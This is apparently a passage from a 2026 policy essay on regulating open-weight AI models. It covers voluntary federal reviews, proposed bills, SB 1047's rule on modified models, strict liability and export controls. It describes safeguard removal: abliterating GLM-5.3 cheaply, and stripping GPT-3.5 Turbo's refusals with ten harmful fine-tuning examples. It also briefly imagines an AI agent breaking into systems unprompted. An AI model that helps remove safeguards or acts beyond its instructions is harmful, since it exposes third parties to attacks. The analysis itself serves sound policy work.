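In the United States, advance review is voluntary. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of the most capable new models. Under the order, companies may give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The reviews began in August, and Wright reported that they exempt open models.

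If so, the exemption is backwards, because open models are the ones a developer can't repair or withdraw after release. Politics may explain the choice. Özcan and colleagues had already noted growing White House support for American leadership in open-weight models, and a review that delayed American releases but not Chinese ones would work against that aim.

Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

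The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stricter protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

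Evaluators inside the company would be well placed to test a model with its safeguards removed, because they would have access first. But the sponsors did not mention open weights or later modifications when they announced the outline. If evaluators tested only the version the company intended to publish, with its refusals intact, a model like GLM-5.3 could look much safer than it would be a week after release.

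The draft's liability rule raises a similar question. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems unprompted better than it fits safeguard removal. If someone removes a model's safeguards and tells it to attack a hospital, that person intended the attack, and the developer would argue that the altered model was no longer its own. To decide, a court would need a clear rule about modified models.

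California's legislature passed such a rule in 2024, in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate model, with its own responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Abliterating GLM-5.3 took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below that threshold, so the original developer of a covered model would have had to plan for such a modification. The EU's guidelines on modifiers leave a similar gap between trivial and enormous changes, but SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for versions in that gap.

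Timing is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Open models are less than a year behind closed ones, so by then developers could have published the weights of models more capable than any now on the market.

### Making developers pay

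Liability could encourage caution without requiring an official to approve each release. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). European politicians are also reconsidering liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

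The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the American non-profit wrote for state legislatures to adopt, goes further. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be "jointly and severally" liable. A victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

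The Future of Life Institute says that publishing weights would not free a developer from responsibility. A victim could then sue a company with money, even if whoever modified the model is anonymous or has none. Liability would also give developers a reason to buy insurance, and insurers a reason to ask for tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

Strict liability could be too blunt, however. A developer that had filtered its data, tested the worst case and released in stages would owe as much for the same harm as one that had done nothing, although it would be less likely to face a claim. A university that released a capable model might be unable to get insurance at any price. A legislature could soften the rule by capping damages for developers whose models passed an independent test with the safeguards removed. It would then have to update the test regularly, or developers would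 learn to pass it without making their models safer.

### Would this end open release?

Most of the AI industry opposes broad restrictions on open models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that more than 250 organisations joined Nvidia and Microsoft in signing the summer's open letter, which asked for targeted measures instead. Slater argues that safety proposals too often assume one company controls a product and everything that happens to it later. Masnick accuses Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, of opposing a ban on such models while wanting to prohibit everything that makes them good.

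The complaint would be justified if the law required safeguards that nobody could remove. No developer can promise that, so the requirement would amount to a ban. But developers could meet a duty to test a model after its safeguards are removed, because a model with little dangerous ability would pass even if its refusals could be removed in minutes. Most open models would pass easily, including nearly all that are small enough to run at home. Slater also found that open-source developers in California had persuaded legislators to change several proposals without abandoning their safety goals.

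For the most capable models, the objection is partly right. If a model could find and exploit flaws in critical software once its safeguards were removed, and filtering reduced that ability only slightly, a test conducted honestly might well prevent its release. Defenders would then lose a useful tool. Hugging Face's staff, for example, relied on an open model during the July break-in. Staged access would let some defenders use the model in the meantime, but it would not satisfy people who need to run it privately or who distrust the company that controls access.

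Compulsory approval would also raise First Amendment issues. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting open release would be a prior restraint, even though the amendment probably does not protect weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats whether weights are protected as unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Stan reports that the bill Senate negotiators were drafting in September offered one such protection by letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. A rule that required developers to publish test results, but not to get approval, would be easier to defend, though it would leave them to decide whether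 to release the model.

### Foreign developers and closed models

Many of the most popular models for safeguard removal are Chinese, and any American duty on developers would have to account for that. Stan reports that the Senate draft would cover the most advanced models, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. All three keep their most capable models closed. A law confined to American frontier companies could therefore require thorough testing of their models while Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba published weights without any official review.

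Gomes concludes that no single country can contain open models by restricting them, and proposes an international institution with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Creating one might take many years. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could help in the meantime, but only at the right chokepoints.

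Governments have some influence over foreign developers, but it is limited. The EU's duties apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Hugging Face could ask for test results from a version of the model with its safeguards removed before hosting any new model above a certain level of ability, and Nvidia's purchase of the company would make it easier for US officials to insist on this. A Chinese developer could use ModelScope instead, but would lose a large foreign audience. Chinese companies may also take precautions without an American law, as Moonshot did when it filtered its data, but these may achieve little, since Moonshot's filtering had only a modest effect on hacking.

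Another complaint is that these duties single out open models when closed ones have some of the same weaknesses. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents and without access to the weights. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and then modify them as freely as published ones.

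OpenAI could respond to that experiment by screening customers' training data, testing each customized model and closing accounts, none of which is possible with a downloaded model. That is a good reason to ask more of a developer before an open release, but the duty need not apply only to open models. A regulator could require every developer to test what people could do with the access it plans to give them. For a chatbot, that would mean trying to get past its filters, and for a fine-tuning service, submitting harmful training examples. A developer planning to publish the weights would have to assume that users could change anything.
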